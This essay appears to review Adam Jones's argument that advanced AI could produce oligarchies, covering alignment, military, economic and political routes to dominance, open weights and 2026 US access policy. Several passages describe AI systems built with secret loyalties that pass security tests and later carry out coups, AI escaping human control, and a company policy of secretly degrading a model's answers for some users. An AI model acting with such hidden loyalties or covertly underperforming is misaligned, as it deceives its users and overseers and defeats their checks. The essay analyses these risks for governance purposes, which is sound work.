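# Adam Jones's argument for preventing AI-enabled oligarchies

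## What Jones argues and how to test it

Adam Jones is an engineer at the AI company Anthropic who has written since 2024 about how advanced AI could concentrate power. Jones uses "advanced AI" to mean systems that can do what most remote workers do, at human level or better in almost every field that matters to the economy. Much AI safety research deals with the worry that such systems would pursue goals their makers never intended. Jones argues that even if that problem were solved, whoever got advanced AI first would control nearly all of the world's capacity to invent and produce, and could use it to dominate everyone else. Jones fears this would lead to an AI-enabled oligarchy, meaning rule by a small group whose power rests on control of advanced AI.

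Jones argues that people have to prevent an AI-enabled oligarchy before advanced AI arrives. Laws bind the powerful only when somebody can enforce them, and he doubts that anyone could enforce regulations against a company or state with overwhelming technological superiority. He warns that those who wait may face an adversary with a thousand times the intellectual resources of everyone else. A reader could accept this and still doubt that one actor would get that far ahead, or that anybody could do much in advance to prevent it.

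### Jones's position and writings

Before joining Anthropic, Jones led training programmes at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering AI safety, and advised the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI safety policy. At Anthropic he works on the infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. He still thinks the world might end up in a stable totalitarian state if few people control powerful AI, though he also fears catastrophic misuse if many people control it.

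Jones now works at Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models in the world and so could be the first mover, meaning the company or state that gets advanced AI before its rivals. In January 2025, while still at BlueDot, he suggested that people overlook these risks partly because AI companies and governments find it awkward to write about dangers in which they are the "baddies", and because they have largely set the terms of the discussion. That explanation now applies to his own employer. He allowed that there were exceptions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had acknowledged the problem in a 2022 interview and pointed out that the board could fire him. The board later tried to remove him, but he soon returned to his post.

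This gives readers reason to check whether a proposed remedy favours the companies already in front, though it doesn't bear on whether the argument is true. Konwinski (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, saying that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Konwinski still accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons.

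A company that got there first would not necessarily stay in charge either. A commenter on Jones's 2025 essay expected the government with authority over the leading company to take effective control of the project as soon as officials realised its potential. Tensions between companies and governments have already emerged. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning of how these risks will materialise.

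*What risks does AI pose?* (Jones, 2024), a general survey dated 21 February 2024, listed concentration of power, leading to authoritarianism and greater inequality, among many harms that ranged from discrimination to bioterrorism. BlueDot included the survey in its podcast of course readings, so people entering the field through BlueDot could meet the idea early. Jones then wrote two essays specifically on oligarchy, *How might AI-enabled oligarchies arise?* and *Preventing AI oligarchies: important, neglected and tractable work*. rssed, a site that collects developers' blog feeds, lists them side by side between the February survey and his posts on BlueDot's June 2024 course, which suggests that he published both between February and June 2024.

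*Alignment Is Not All You Need*, published on 2 January 2025, discusses the power problem alongside two others. Jones then read more than fifty AI safety plans and spoke to over ten researchers for a survey of strategies, which BlueDot Impact published and he updated in June 2025. The survey opens with a plan for a "good" international coalition to develop advanced AI before anyone else, which only makes sense if people can still influence who develops it first. Jones has continued to write about AI and power since moving to Anthropic. His newest blog posts include *How AGI could kill US democracy* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly what he elsewhere calls advanced AI) and *Open source doesn't solve AI power concentration*.

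### What remains after alignment

Jones says *Alignment Is Not All You Need* is for readers who accept that human-level AI might arrive within a few years. He begins with the three risks that people in AI safety usually list. Malfunctions are mistakes by systems that are not yet good enough, and Jones describes the common view that they will largely disappear as AI improves. Misuse means people using AI for harmful ends such as bioterrorism, against which existing defences and better security offer a good deal of protection. Misalignment means that a system's goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and researchers have worked on it for years without knowing how to solve it.

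Jones then describes three problems, each of which would remain even if the ones before it were solved. The coordination problem is that even if researchers find a way to align AI, developers in a race might fail to apply it properly, and a careful developer who slows down may hand the lead to a careless one. Even if the whole world agreed to deploy only aligned systems, the first actor to have one could gain military, economic and political dominance, which Jones calls the power distribution problem. If that actor chose not to dominate anybody, there would still be the economic transition problem. Advanced AI would do the work that people now sell, and it is unclear how people would keep any economic power once employers no longer needed them.

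Jones had not seen these concerns set out briefly in one place, but he does not claim that any of them are new. He also concedes that they might count as misuse. They are still worth treating separately, because defences against misuse depend on somebody stronger than the misuser, such as a police force that catches a bioterrorist or a company whose model refuses a harmful request. When the possible misuser is the company that trained the model or the state that commands the police, nobody is left to operate those defences.

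Each step of Jones's argument assumes that the previous step went well, so the argument shows that concentrated power could still be a problem even if alignment succeeds. Jones gives no probability that the world will reach that point. Someone who expects misaligned AI to take control from its makers could accept the whole argument and still work on alignment first, because a human oligarchy requires humans who control their AI.

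### Aligned with whom?

Jones's argument depends on what "alignment" means. He was thinking mainly of intent alignment, which he defines as getting an AI system to try to do what its creators intend. This definition doesn't require those intentions to be good, so an intent-aligned system that serves a would-be dictator is, from an engineering point of view, working correctly. Other people use the word to mean alignment with human values, where the system acts in the interests of humanity regardless of what its owners want.

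In the comments on Jones's essay, one reader argued that companies would have every reason to apply a working alignment method, since failing to apply it would be as deadly for them as not having one. The reader also argued that people would not need to keep control of the economy themselves, because AI that shared human values would use the world's resources for humanity's benefit.

In his reply, Jones agreed that if alignment means getting AI to act in the best interests of humans, achieving it would probably also take care of power distribution and the economic transition. He preferred the narrower meaning because it splits a very large problem into parts that people can work on, and because it seemed to be what many developers were aiming for. He also pointed out that the reader's argument about self-interest fails on the narrower meaning. A system that served its creators' interests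 could turn out fine for them and badly for the world, so their fear of dying would not protect anyone else.

The reader accepted this and admitted to using the word in one sense for coordination and in the other for the economy. The reader then drew a conclusion that Jones had not. With intent-aligned AI, the group that wins the race controls the economy through its machines, so everyone else depends on that group for food. With luck, the group might let all of humanity vote on what the AI should do, or use its AI to build another that acts in humanity's interests and then give up control. Either way, the economic transition problem becomes part of the power distribution problem. This seems right, at least where a single group wins outright. It also makes the question of who controls advanced AI more central than Jones's list of three suggests.

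Jones's statement that the three problems exist independently of alignment is therefore true for intent alignment but mostly false for alignment with human values. How much this matters depends on which kind of alignment developers achieve. Another commenter thought that AI which follows instructions was both easier to build and more likely than AI with good values of its own. If so, Jones is worrying about the right case. Alignment with human values also wouldn't completely solve the power problem, because somebody would have to choose the values. Jones touches on this in a footnote, where he asks whose ethics an advanced AI should accept if there are no objective moral facts. A small group that chose those values for everyone would hold a great deal of power, even if it never gave the system another order.

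Jones supposes that AI reliably does what its *creators* want. *Extreme power concentration*, a map of research directions on the online forum LessWrong, starts from nearly the same supposition, but with *operators* in place of creators. These are usually the same people until a government takes over a laboratory or a thief copies the model. After that, an obedient system serves whoever gives the instructions, so the good character of its creators no longer protects anybody.

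### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The title of Jones's 2024 essay on preventing oligarchies refers to three tests that effective altruists, who try to find out where money or work does the most good, use to choose between problems. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from an organisation that gives careers advice, applies the same tests to this danger under the names scale, neglectedness and solvability. The standard formula multiplies them:

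good done per extra person = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Each term has an exact meaning:

- Importance is the good that comes from solving 1 per cent of the problem. For a danger that lies in the future, that means removing 1 per cent of the risk.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1 per cent more effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person increases the total effort.

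When the three are multiplied the percentages cancel, which leaves good done per person.

If 100 people work on a problem and each doubling of their number removes a tenth of the original risk, the 101st person removes about 0.14 per cent of it. With 10,000 people and the same return to doubling, the next person removes about 0.0014 per cent, a hundredth as much. Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour only because early workers tend to find the easier gains. It doesn't matter if nobody can make progress, because the formula multiplies its terms and a tractability of zero makes the product zero.

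Jones does not name these tests in *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, so matching his statements to them is a reconstruction. On importance, he calls his three problems, including oligarchy, "huge hurdles" and says the world needs solutions before advanced AI arrives. Oligarchy is particularly important if, as he claims, a first mover's dominance could be permanent, because a permanent harm outweighs almost any harm that people can later undo. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that people who gain power through AI would probably use AI to keep it. Importance also depends on how likely the outcome is, but Jones gives no probability, so readers have to estimate it themselves.

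Jones considers these problems neglected, writing that the wider world has "barely started" to think coherently about them. This was an impression from early 2025, not based on a count, and the literature has grown since. How neglected the problems are also depends heavily on whom one counts. Many people in governments, courts and universities work against concentrated power in general, as 80,000 Hours points out, but only a small number work on concentration driven by AI. If the general work carries over to AI, the problem is less neglected than it looks. Jones gives a reason to think that much of it would not, since courts and regulators depend on being able to enforce their decisions.

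The best evidence for tractability is another of Jones's replies in the comments. The reader had argued that nobody would be able to make a selfish winner of the race share. Jones agreed, but said the time to act was before anyone won, because "we can shape the world today" so that the winner is more likely to act in humanity's best interests. This is the weakest of the three supports, because Jones doesn't say how to do that, and much of the essay explains why popular remedies such as regulation, open release of models and a universal basic income would fall short. The only concrete suggestion in the exchange came from the reader, who wanted to keep revenge-seeking psychopaths out of the leadership of the top laboratories. 80,000 Hours is more guarded, saying that so few people have tried anything that it is hard to tell what works, though it sees several reasons for optimism.

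Tractability can also be negative, which is easy to miss in a formula that multiplies three seemingly positive numbers. Helping a company that seems trustworthy win the race makes an oligarchy less likely if the company is trustworthy and stays that way. If it isn't, or if a government takes it over, the same work helps create the oligarchy it was meant to prevent.

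## How advanced AI could produce an oligarchy

The machines of the industrial revolution amplified human work, so factory owners still needed people to run them. Jones thinks advanced AI might replace workers instead, so whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate. This would affect politics as well as wages. Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that democracy has relied on implicit guardrails. One is that soldiers and civil servants can refuse orders they think are wrong, which they couldn't do if machines had taken their jobs.

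In *Why are people building AI systems?*, Jones (2024) estimated how much AI companies could earn by replacing workers. He started from McKinsey's estimate that AI could add $2.6 to 4.4 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. If AI companies kept a quarter of that, which Jones admitted was a guess, they would earn roughly $0.7 to 1.1 trillion a year. He then considered future systems that could do an entire remote job. Jobs that people can do fully remotely account for 46 per cent of US wages, so he suggested that AI companies might capture almost half of wages in developed countries.

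The 46 per cent matches an estimate by Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, who were studying the pandemic, not AI. They used surveys of what each occupation involves to rule out those that people clearly can't do from home, such as those that require working outdoors every day. This left 37 per cent of US jobs, which make up 46 per cent of wages because they pay more than average. Dingel and Neiman consider 37 per cent an upper bound on the jobs that people could do entirely from home, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. The estimate doesn't cover which of those jobs AI can do. Jones said in a footnote that he made no claim about whether full automation was feasible, whether governments would block it or whether the workers would find other jobs.

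Jones also assumes too quickly that the wages AI replaces would become revenue for AI companies. He imagines companies hiring an experienced AI software engineer for the minimum wage, but then the customer would keep most of the salary it once paid a human engineer. If AI companies kept a quarter, as in his first calculation, they would receive about 11.5 per cent of US wages. That would still be a vast income for a few firms, but much less than half of US wages.

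### Military dominance

Jones expects the first actor with advanced AI to develop far better weapons and defences than anyone else. For this to amount to dominance, the first mover has to get past nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce because it can strike back even after an attack. In his February 2024 survey of AI risks, Jones listed several ways in which AI could weaken that ability:

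- It could find nuclear-armed submarines by analysing sensor data.
- It could steer missiles in mid-air towards mobile launchers.
- It could improve one side's missile defences much more than the other's.
- It could carry out cyberattacks that disable a rival's weapons.

A first mover that managed all this could threaten rivals still trying to catch up and order them to stop.

The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that better AI would let an attacker disarm a rival. Jones noted that missile defence has always been very difficult and that experts disagree about how vulnerable submarines are. Sceptics point out that drones with short battery lives and limited sensors would have to search huge areas of ocean. The attacker would also have to succeed almost completely, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Even if AI designed the necessary drones and interceptors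 in a week, somebody would still have to build and deploy them, and rivals might notice.

Rivals who noticed a bid for military dominance would have a reason to attack early. The same survey cites international relations research finding that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war, because a state that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now. The bid could therefore end in nuclear war rather than an oligarchy. This route is also mainly open to states, since a company has no army and would need to work with a government or take one over.

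### Economic dominance

A company could get much further by selling services. In his survey, Jones borrows an argument from Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, that broadly capable AI could create global winner-take-all markets. Whoever had the best system could offer the best deal on a wide range of services, and the profits would pay for the next system. The rising cost of AI also helps the leaders. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems have been getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers since the 1970s became smaller and more spread out. The few who can afford such systems might capture all the value the systems create.

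High costs keep out newcomers, but for one leading company to pull away from another, AI has to speed up AI research. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its closest rival. If the capability of AI systems doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If AI then speeds up research so much that capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's systems 64 times as capable. The rival will reach that level six months later, but by then the leader may have bought up chips, broken into the rival's computers or won over a government.

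This speed-up is the least certain part of the economic route. Research also needs experiments, and experiments need computing power, which a company can't increase by adding more AI researchers. The rival may also be automating its own research, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its models. Several companies could therefore stay roughly level, and none could dictate terms to the others. That wouldn't help people who had lost their jobs to these companies' AI, though, and the companies could still be few enough to form an oligarchy.

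### Political dominance

Jones covers political dominance in one sentence of *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, where he says that those who control AI could set global policy. He doesn't explain how they would get people to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a detailed answer for a single country. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought thinks that a very small group or even one person could carry one out, including in an established democracy, and describes three ways AI makes this easier.

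The most direct route is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, and enough of them may refuse to stop him. If he has already replaced them with AI systems that answer only to him, he no longer needs their cooperation. This route requires no deception, but it works only after AI has replaced a large share of these people. That would give officers, judges and legislators time to object, though they might accept the replacement for another reason, such as keeping up with a foreign army.

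A company's leaders, who usually have no soldiers to replace with AI, could build secret loyalties into the systems they sell. Forethought gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the person who had them built. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that people who control advanced AI might take over whole economies, militaries and governments. Secret loyalties could reach all three if everyone bought AI from the same supplier. The plotters would have to hide the loyalty from their colleagues and the customer's testers, which would be easier if AI systems did most of the work of building and checking the next generation.

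The third possibility is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public or hack their opponents, until they were strong enough to take power. They wouldn't need to hide anything inside the AI, because their advantage would come from having an AI that others lack. A company might also withhold a model at first because it seemed unsafe, then later use it to gain power.

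These methods are also relevant to the objection that governments will step in before any company can dominate. Governments, unlike companies, have police and armies, so officials could seize a company's data centres or order it to withdraw a model.

But if a government takes control of advanced AI, whoever runs the government controls it too, and that is when openly loyal AI is most dangerous. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AI could threaten liberty either by strengthening surveillance until the state becomes despotic or by strengthening private actors until the state loses its legitimacy. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think that free societies need a balance between a capable state and a public that can restrain it. So although the objection is a good reason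 to doubt that a company would end up in charge, it is a much weaker reason to doubt that a small group would.

Once a small group had power, AI could also help the group keep it. Drawing on work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, Jones writes in his survey that AI could censor messages, track dissidents and operate weapons, so a totalitarian government would no longer need millions of citizens to work for it. Such governments have often fallen when a dictator died, but AI systems don't die in the same way, so they could keep a regime going through a change of leader.

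### When nobody needs the workers

Jones's economic transition problem would remain even if the first mover chose not to dominate anyone, because much of people's influence comes from being useful. Workers can strike and taxpayers fund the state, so employers and governments have self-interested reasons to treat them fairly well.

Luke Drago, a colleague of Jones's at BlueDot, named the loss of these reasons the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which countries that get most of their wealth from resources such as oil tend to have poor institutions and high inequality. A government that depends on taxing wages does better when its people are healthy and educated, but one that depends on oil can pay the people who run the oilfields and protect the government, and neglect everyone else. Jones fears that AI would put the whole world in this position. He doubts that a state would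 keep paying a universal basic income to people who offered it nothing in return, and he finds it even harder to imagine the US sharing its AI wealth with Russia or China.

The analogy between oil and AI has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it used the money to build up a public fund and a generous welfare state. Perhaps the resource curse mostly affects countries whose institutions were already weak, in which case rich democracies might handle AI wealth fairly well. Oil revenue also usually goes straight to the state, while private companies own most advanced AI. A government that wanted the money from AI would have to tax those companies, and might find voters useful allies in doing so.

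AI could also be worse than oil because it could let a government do without its people entirely. Norway's government continued to need Norwegians as nurses, police officers and soldiers, and even the harshest oil state needs some of its people. No government has ever been able to do without them all, so we can't tell from Norway's success whether good institutions would survive if one could.

Jones disputes the common view that new jobs will appear, as they did after earlier inventions. He argues that AI could do the new jobs too, and that people would have less time to adapt. The industrial revolution took about 60 years, and he thinks this change might take three. He also doesn't think manual work would protect people for long. AI could do the work of millions of robotics engineers, and even before the robots arrived, everyone who had lost an office job would compete for the remaining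 manual jobs, so wages would crash.

Some economists have a better reply, based on comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, there would not be enough of it to do everything, so employers would profit by using AI where its lead was greatest and hiring people for the rest. Jones rejects this argument. It probably shows that people could find some work, but not that they could live on the pay. If AI can do an hour of somebody's work for ten cents' worth of computing, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than ten cents an hour. Wages would hold up only if computing power stayed scarce and expensive, so much of this disagreement depends on how fast companies can build data centres and power stations.

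People who own property would still earn income from it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument by Rudolf Laine, whom Jones also recommends, that this would freeze inequality in place. If everyone had equally good AI investment advice, everyone's savings would grow at the same rate. A person with $10 million would always have a thousand times as much as a person with $10,000, however rich both became, and nobody could close the gap by working or starting a business. Taxes could change this, but only if somebody had the power to impose them.

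If AI started to make workers unnecessary, their share of national income would fall. But that share falls whenever profits, rents or other incomes grow faster than pay, so a fall would not prove that AI was responsible. The economist Paul Krugman traces the concentration of American wealth and power to a rightward turn in US politics in the 1980s, long before AI could replace workers. Falling pay in the jobs that AI does best, combined with rising output at the companies that employ people in those jobs, would be much stronger evidence.

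### Elections that stop mattering

People without economic leverage would still have the vote, which is the main reason to think a democracy could escape the intelligence curse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, thinks the vote might become ineffective even without a coup.

In Hadshar's scenario, as AI takes over more work, its owners become extraordinarily rich, and governments have more and more reason to look after their interests. They can also carry out very large projects with AI workforces. Because they employ few people, strikes don't stop them and public outcry doesn't cost them their staff. AI also makes events faster and harder to follow, so ordinary people struggle to see who is making the decisions or to organise against them. The country still has courts, newspapers and contested elections, but a small elite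 has already settled the most important questions. She told 80,000 Hours that existing checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed, and that they may not work on people with vast numbers of fast AI workers.

This route avoids several difficulties with the others. It doesn't require anyone to disarm a nuclear power or build secret loyalties into robots, and it could happen even if several companies had similarly capable AI. It also takes longer, which is its main weakness as a prediction. For years, voters could elect politicians who promised to tax the AI companies or break them up, and officials could carry this out. The scenario only works if voters don't notice in time, can't agree on what to do, or elect politicians who then side with the owners.

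All of these things already happen in politics, but none is certain. Because the very rich already have so much influence in the United States, Krugman expects AI to do more harm there than in a more equal country. The one exception he allows is that the effects of AI might provoke a backlash against oligarchy.

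## Whether many or few should control advanced AI

Letting more people control advanced AI is the obvious way to prevent a small group from using it to dominate everyone else, but Jones also fears that some of those people would use it for catastrophic ends such as bioterrorism. Efforts to reduce one danger can therefore make the other worse. If anyone can download a model, terrorists can too, but a rule that keeps it from them leaves it with a few companies and officials.

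### Access for everyone

The simplest answer is to give everyone access to advanced AI, a view Jones associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Jones's first objection is that this depends on whoever builds it first being nice enough to share. This seems right about the leader, but companies that are behind may have selfish reasons to give their models away, such as winning users or forcing down the leader's prices. People might therefore get a free model even if the leader doesn't share, though probably not the best one.

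Jones's second objection concerns open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. He argues that this would only shift dominance from the model's developer to whoever has the most computing power. If two actors have the same model but one has 10,000 times as many chips, that actor can run about 10,000 times as many copies.

How much this matters depends on what people need the model for. A tenant who wants to know whether an eviction is legal needs one good answer, and the landlord gains little from asking the same model a thousand times. But in a race to invent something, the actor with more copies of the model will usually win. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine draw a similar distinction in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think extra intelligence can be enormously valuable in races and winner-take-all markets, but much less so when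 somebody lacks a crucial piece of information or has to wait for a physical process. They know of no general argument that either case matters more.

Computer security is somewhere in between. A hospital could use an open model to find flaws in its own software, and if it fixed nearly all of them, an attacker running more copies of the model would find little. But if the software had thousands of flaws, the attacker could probably still find one that the hospital had missed.

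Open weights also help when a supplier cuts people off. After the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. But he added that no other country was close to the US in building data centres or producing chips. A foreign business could keep working with a Chinese model, but its government would still be far weaker than a first mover with American computing power.

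Free models can also keep prices down. Drago and Laine imagine an AI that does most of a skilled job for $20,000 a year, which is cheap enough for a company to replace an employee but too expensive for most individuals. Competition from open models would make that price hard to sustain. However, running a powerful model at home costs more than using a commercial provider, because providers save money by pooling requests from many users. Most people would still have to rent computing power, so they would need several independent companies willing to rent it to them.

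Jones is therefore right that open weights wouldn't prevent dominance, but they could still make ordinary people harder to exploit or cut off. One drawback is that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They can't take the model back if it turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

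### One winner or many owners

A commenter on Jones's 2025 essay thought it would be safer if only one actor had advanced AI. They didn't want China and Russia to develop their own advanced AI, and were even more worried about individuals owning superhuman AI, because one person bent on revenge could cause a catastrophe. They would rather trust the winner of the AI race than trust every owner, especially since the winner would be one of those owners anyway.

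As a made-up example, suppose each possible owner has a 99 per cent chance of being trustworthy, and one untrustworthy owner is enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent with a single owner, but about 63 per cent with 100 independent owners, because that is the chance that at least one of them is untrustworthy.

But this assumes that the other owners can't stop a misuser. If they could use their own AI to do so 99 times out of 100, the risk with 100 owners would fall to about 1 per cent, the same as with a single winner whom nobody could stop. The commenter's preference therefore depends on defence being difficult. It also depends on the winner being at least as trustworthy as the average owner, which is doubtful if the race attracts people who want power.

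The commenter doubted that anyone could make a selfish winner share, and also thought that nobody should want a good winner to share with people who might be worse. Jones agreed that having several powerful adversaries control AI "seems like not a good plan", but he still proposed acting before anybody won.

This is a reasonable reply, because the commenter's dilemma begins only after somebody has won. But Jones didn't say whether he would prefer a trustworthy winner or no decisive winner. Somebody who wanted a trustworthy winner might help the most responsible company get ahead, which is what somebody who wanted no winner would try to avoid.

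### Stopping dangerous weapons from spreading

A commenter in a discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile made a more detailed case for narrow control. They argued that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make weapons that are cheap to build and very hard to defend against. One example was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which they thought could threaten everyone on Earth. In their view, somebody would then have to stop people from running unrestricted superintelligence, which would take a great deal of power. As training became cheaper, this enforcer would have to keep expanding its surveillance, unless it acted early to disable every unapproved project.

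The commenter considered other ways to deal with the danger and thought that none would be enough alone:

- Defences would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could cheaply design. Even if such defences were possible, people would need time to install them, and nobody could recall a model released too early.
- Deterrence works for nuclear weapons because few states have them. With many owners, a terrorist or a miscalculation would eventually lead to their use.
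- Controls on materials might require watching every order and every laboratory, which could take more policing than restricting the AI itself.

If even one such weapon is possible, that is a powerful argument against giving everyone the most capable models. Another participant agreed that some concentration was probably necessary, but was unsure how much. They suggested that if capabilities were fairly even, people might be able to spread power and build their defences at the same time.

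The commenter was also fairly relaxed about the worst case, in which one person controls everything, because they thought AI would make a good life so cheap that a little altruism would be enough to provide for everybody. This is hard to accept, given that the Soviet government exported grain during the famine of 1932–33 when it could have kept the grain and fed more people. A ruler might also start out generous and change his mind, and people with no power could do nothing about it.

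However, even if AI is restricted to a few systems to keep dangerous models scarce, many people could still have a say in what those systems do. The same commenter suggested that Congress could vote on an AI's priorities, or that the AI could consult digital stand-ins for the voters.

Another reader of Jones's essay made a similar point, objecting that the name "power distribution" almost assumed the solution was to spread power. They proposed four separate problems instead. Distributive justice means resolving conflicting interests fairly. Stewardship means ensuring that nobody seizes the AI and that it doesn't pass to somebody malicious or irresponsible. Trustworthiness means giving people rational grounds to believe that the first two will continue. Buy-in means getting enough support for the plan to go ahead, even if that requires compromises on fairness.

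Someone else called this unrealistically idealistic, because governments would decide how to use AI. The reader replied that a government would still have to weigh competing interests, keep control of the system and win some support from society, unless it planned to use the AI to enforce its will. Jones is worried about that exception. Rulers need support only while other people can withhold something the rulers want, so people would have to secure their say before the AI made their cooperation unnecessary.

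### The case for wide control

Drago and Laine accept that AI could help people start pandemics or carry out cyberattacks, but they think locking down the laboratories would be the most likely way to bring about the intelligence curse. Whoever ran a single national project would control both technological progress and the means of economic production. They compare promises to give up such power later with the Marxist-Leninist idea that a temporary dictatorship would wither away, when in practice it helped Stalin build a stronger state.

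They propose instead making the world safer before spreading AI widely. They want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, public health agencies to look for new pathogens in wastewater, and buildings to kill airborne germs with ultraviolet light. No single defence would stop every threat, but several together might stop nearly all of them. They also expect a major AI catastrophe to make the public accept emergency powers that governments would never give back, so they think people who care about liberty should be especially keen to prevent misuse.

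Drago and Laine also argue that spreading AI would make it harder for an AI to escape human control and take over, because the rest of the world would be better able to resist. They acknowledge that this might not hold if an AI could improve itself extremely quickly. They also don't want to spread AI to everyone, because they think restricting the capabilities of totalitarian states would help prevent concentrated power.

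The main difficulty with Drago and Laine's plan is that the models might arrive before the defences, because a city can't replace its ventilation in the few months between one generation of models and the next. In that case somebody would have to delay the models' release, which would give that person some of the power they want to avoid creating.

In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that people gave up too much freedom in response to two real threats. There were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak concludes that no party, not even a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and he doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. The precedents are good evidence that governments exploit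 real threats, but weaker evidence about how much freedom to give up if the next threat could kill most of humanity.

Konwinski complains that companies decide who works at the frontier, and he cites Anthropic as an example. The company adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competitor. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that it had assumed the decision was its to make. He doesn't want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give independent scientists advanced models and the computing power to use them.

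This partly answers Jones's objection to open weights, because the researchers would get computing power as well as a model. Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but researchers don't need equal resources to discover that a company's model is dangerous or has a hidden loyalty. They do need enough access to test the model, which the company might still refuse.

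### Early access in the United States

In 2026 the US government tried to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities without banning the models that have them. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose which partners get it early.

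This gives defenders a head start, since a bank can use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals can use it to attack. The order also encourages access for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so it could bring AI to organisations that would otherwise be easy targets. But it covers only cyber risks. Tests for biological and chemical dangers fall under separate voluntary agreements between developers and a government centre, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The arrangement also cannot hold back open models from abroad. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January that China was about six months behind, which suggests that defenders' head start may be short.

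The order rules out using its provisions to create compulsory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic deny foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both until 1 July. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it involved no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing who got new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

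These events partly support the commenter who expected governments to take control of leading AI projects. Officials gained power over who could use the models, but they didn't take over the companies or decide what the models would do.

The public can't easily check how officials use this power. The administration finished its detailed framework in August but hadn't published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models it covered. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Secret rules like these could strengthen both the executive and the leading companies.

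In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner describes two ways a president could abuse the arrangement. A president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while letting through that of a rival his family had invested in. Conner has no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he objects to letting a president do so alone and in secret.

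Early access is much less worrying if everyone else gets the model soon afterwards. The order limits the government's head start to 30 days but sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have a model to themselves.

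## How neglected the problem is and what can be done

Jones wrote in January 2025 that the world had barely started to think about these problems, but he gave no figures. 80,000 Hours later knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer doing so full-time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

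The map of research directions on LessWrong, which links to work from 2026, puts the number of full-time workers at perhaps a dozen. This is consistent with the other estimate, but both are guesses by people who want others to join them. The map lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, which its author belongs to. The 80,000 Hours list of interested organisations includes Forethought, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Institute for Law & AI, but not Formation Research or EuroSafeAI. The lists overlap so little that each has probably missed people.

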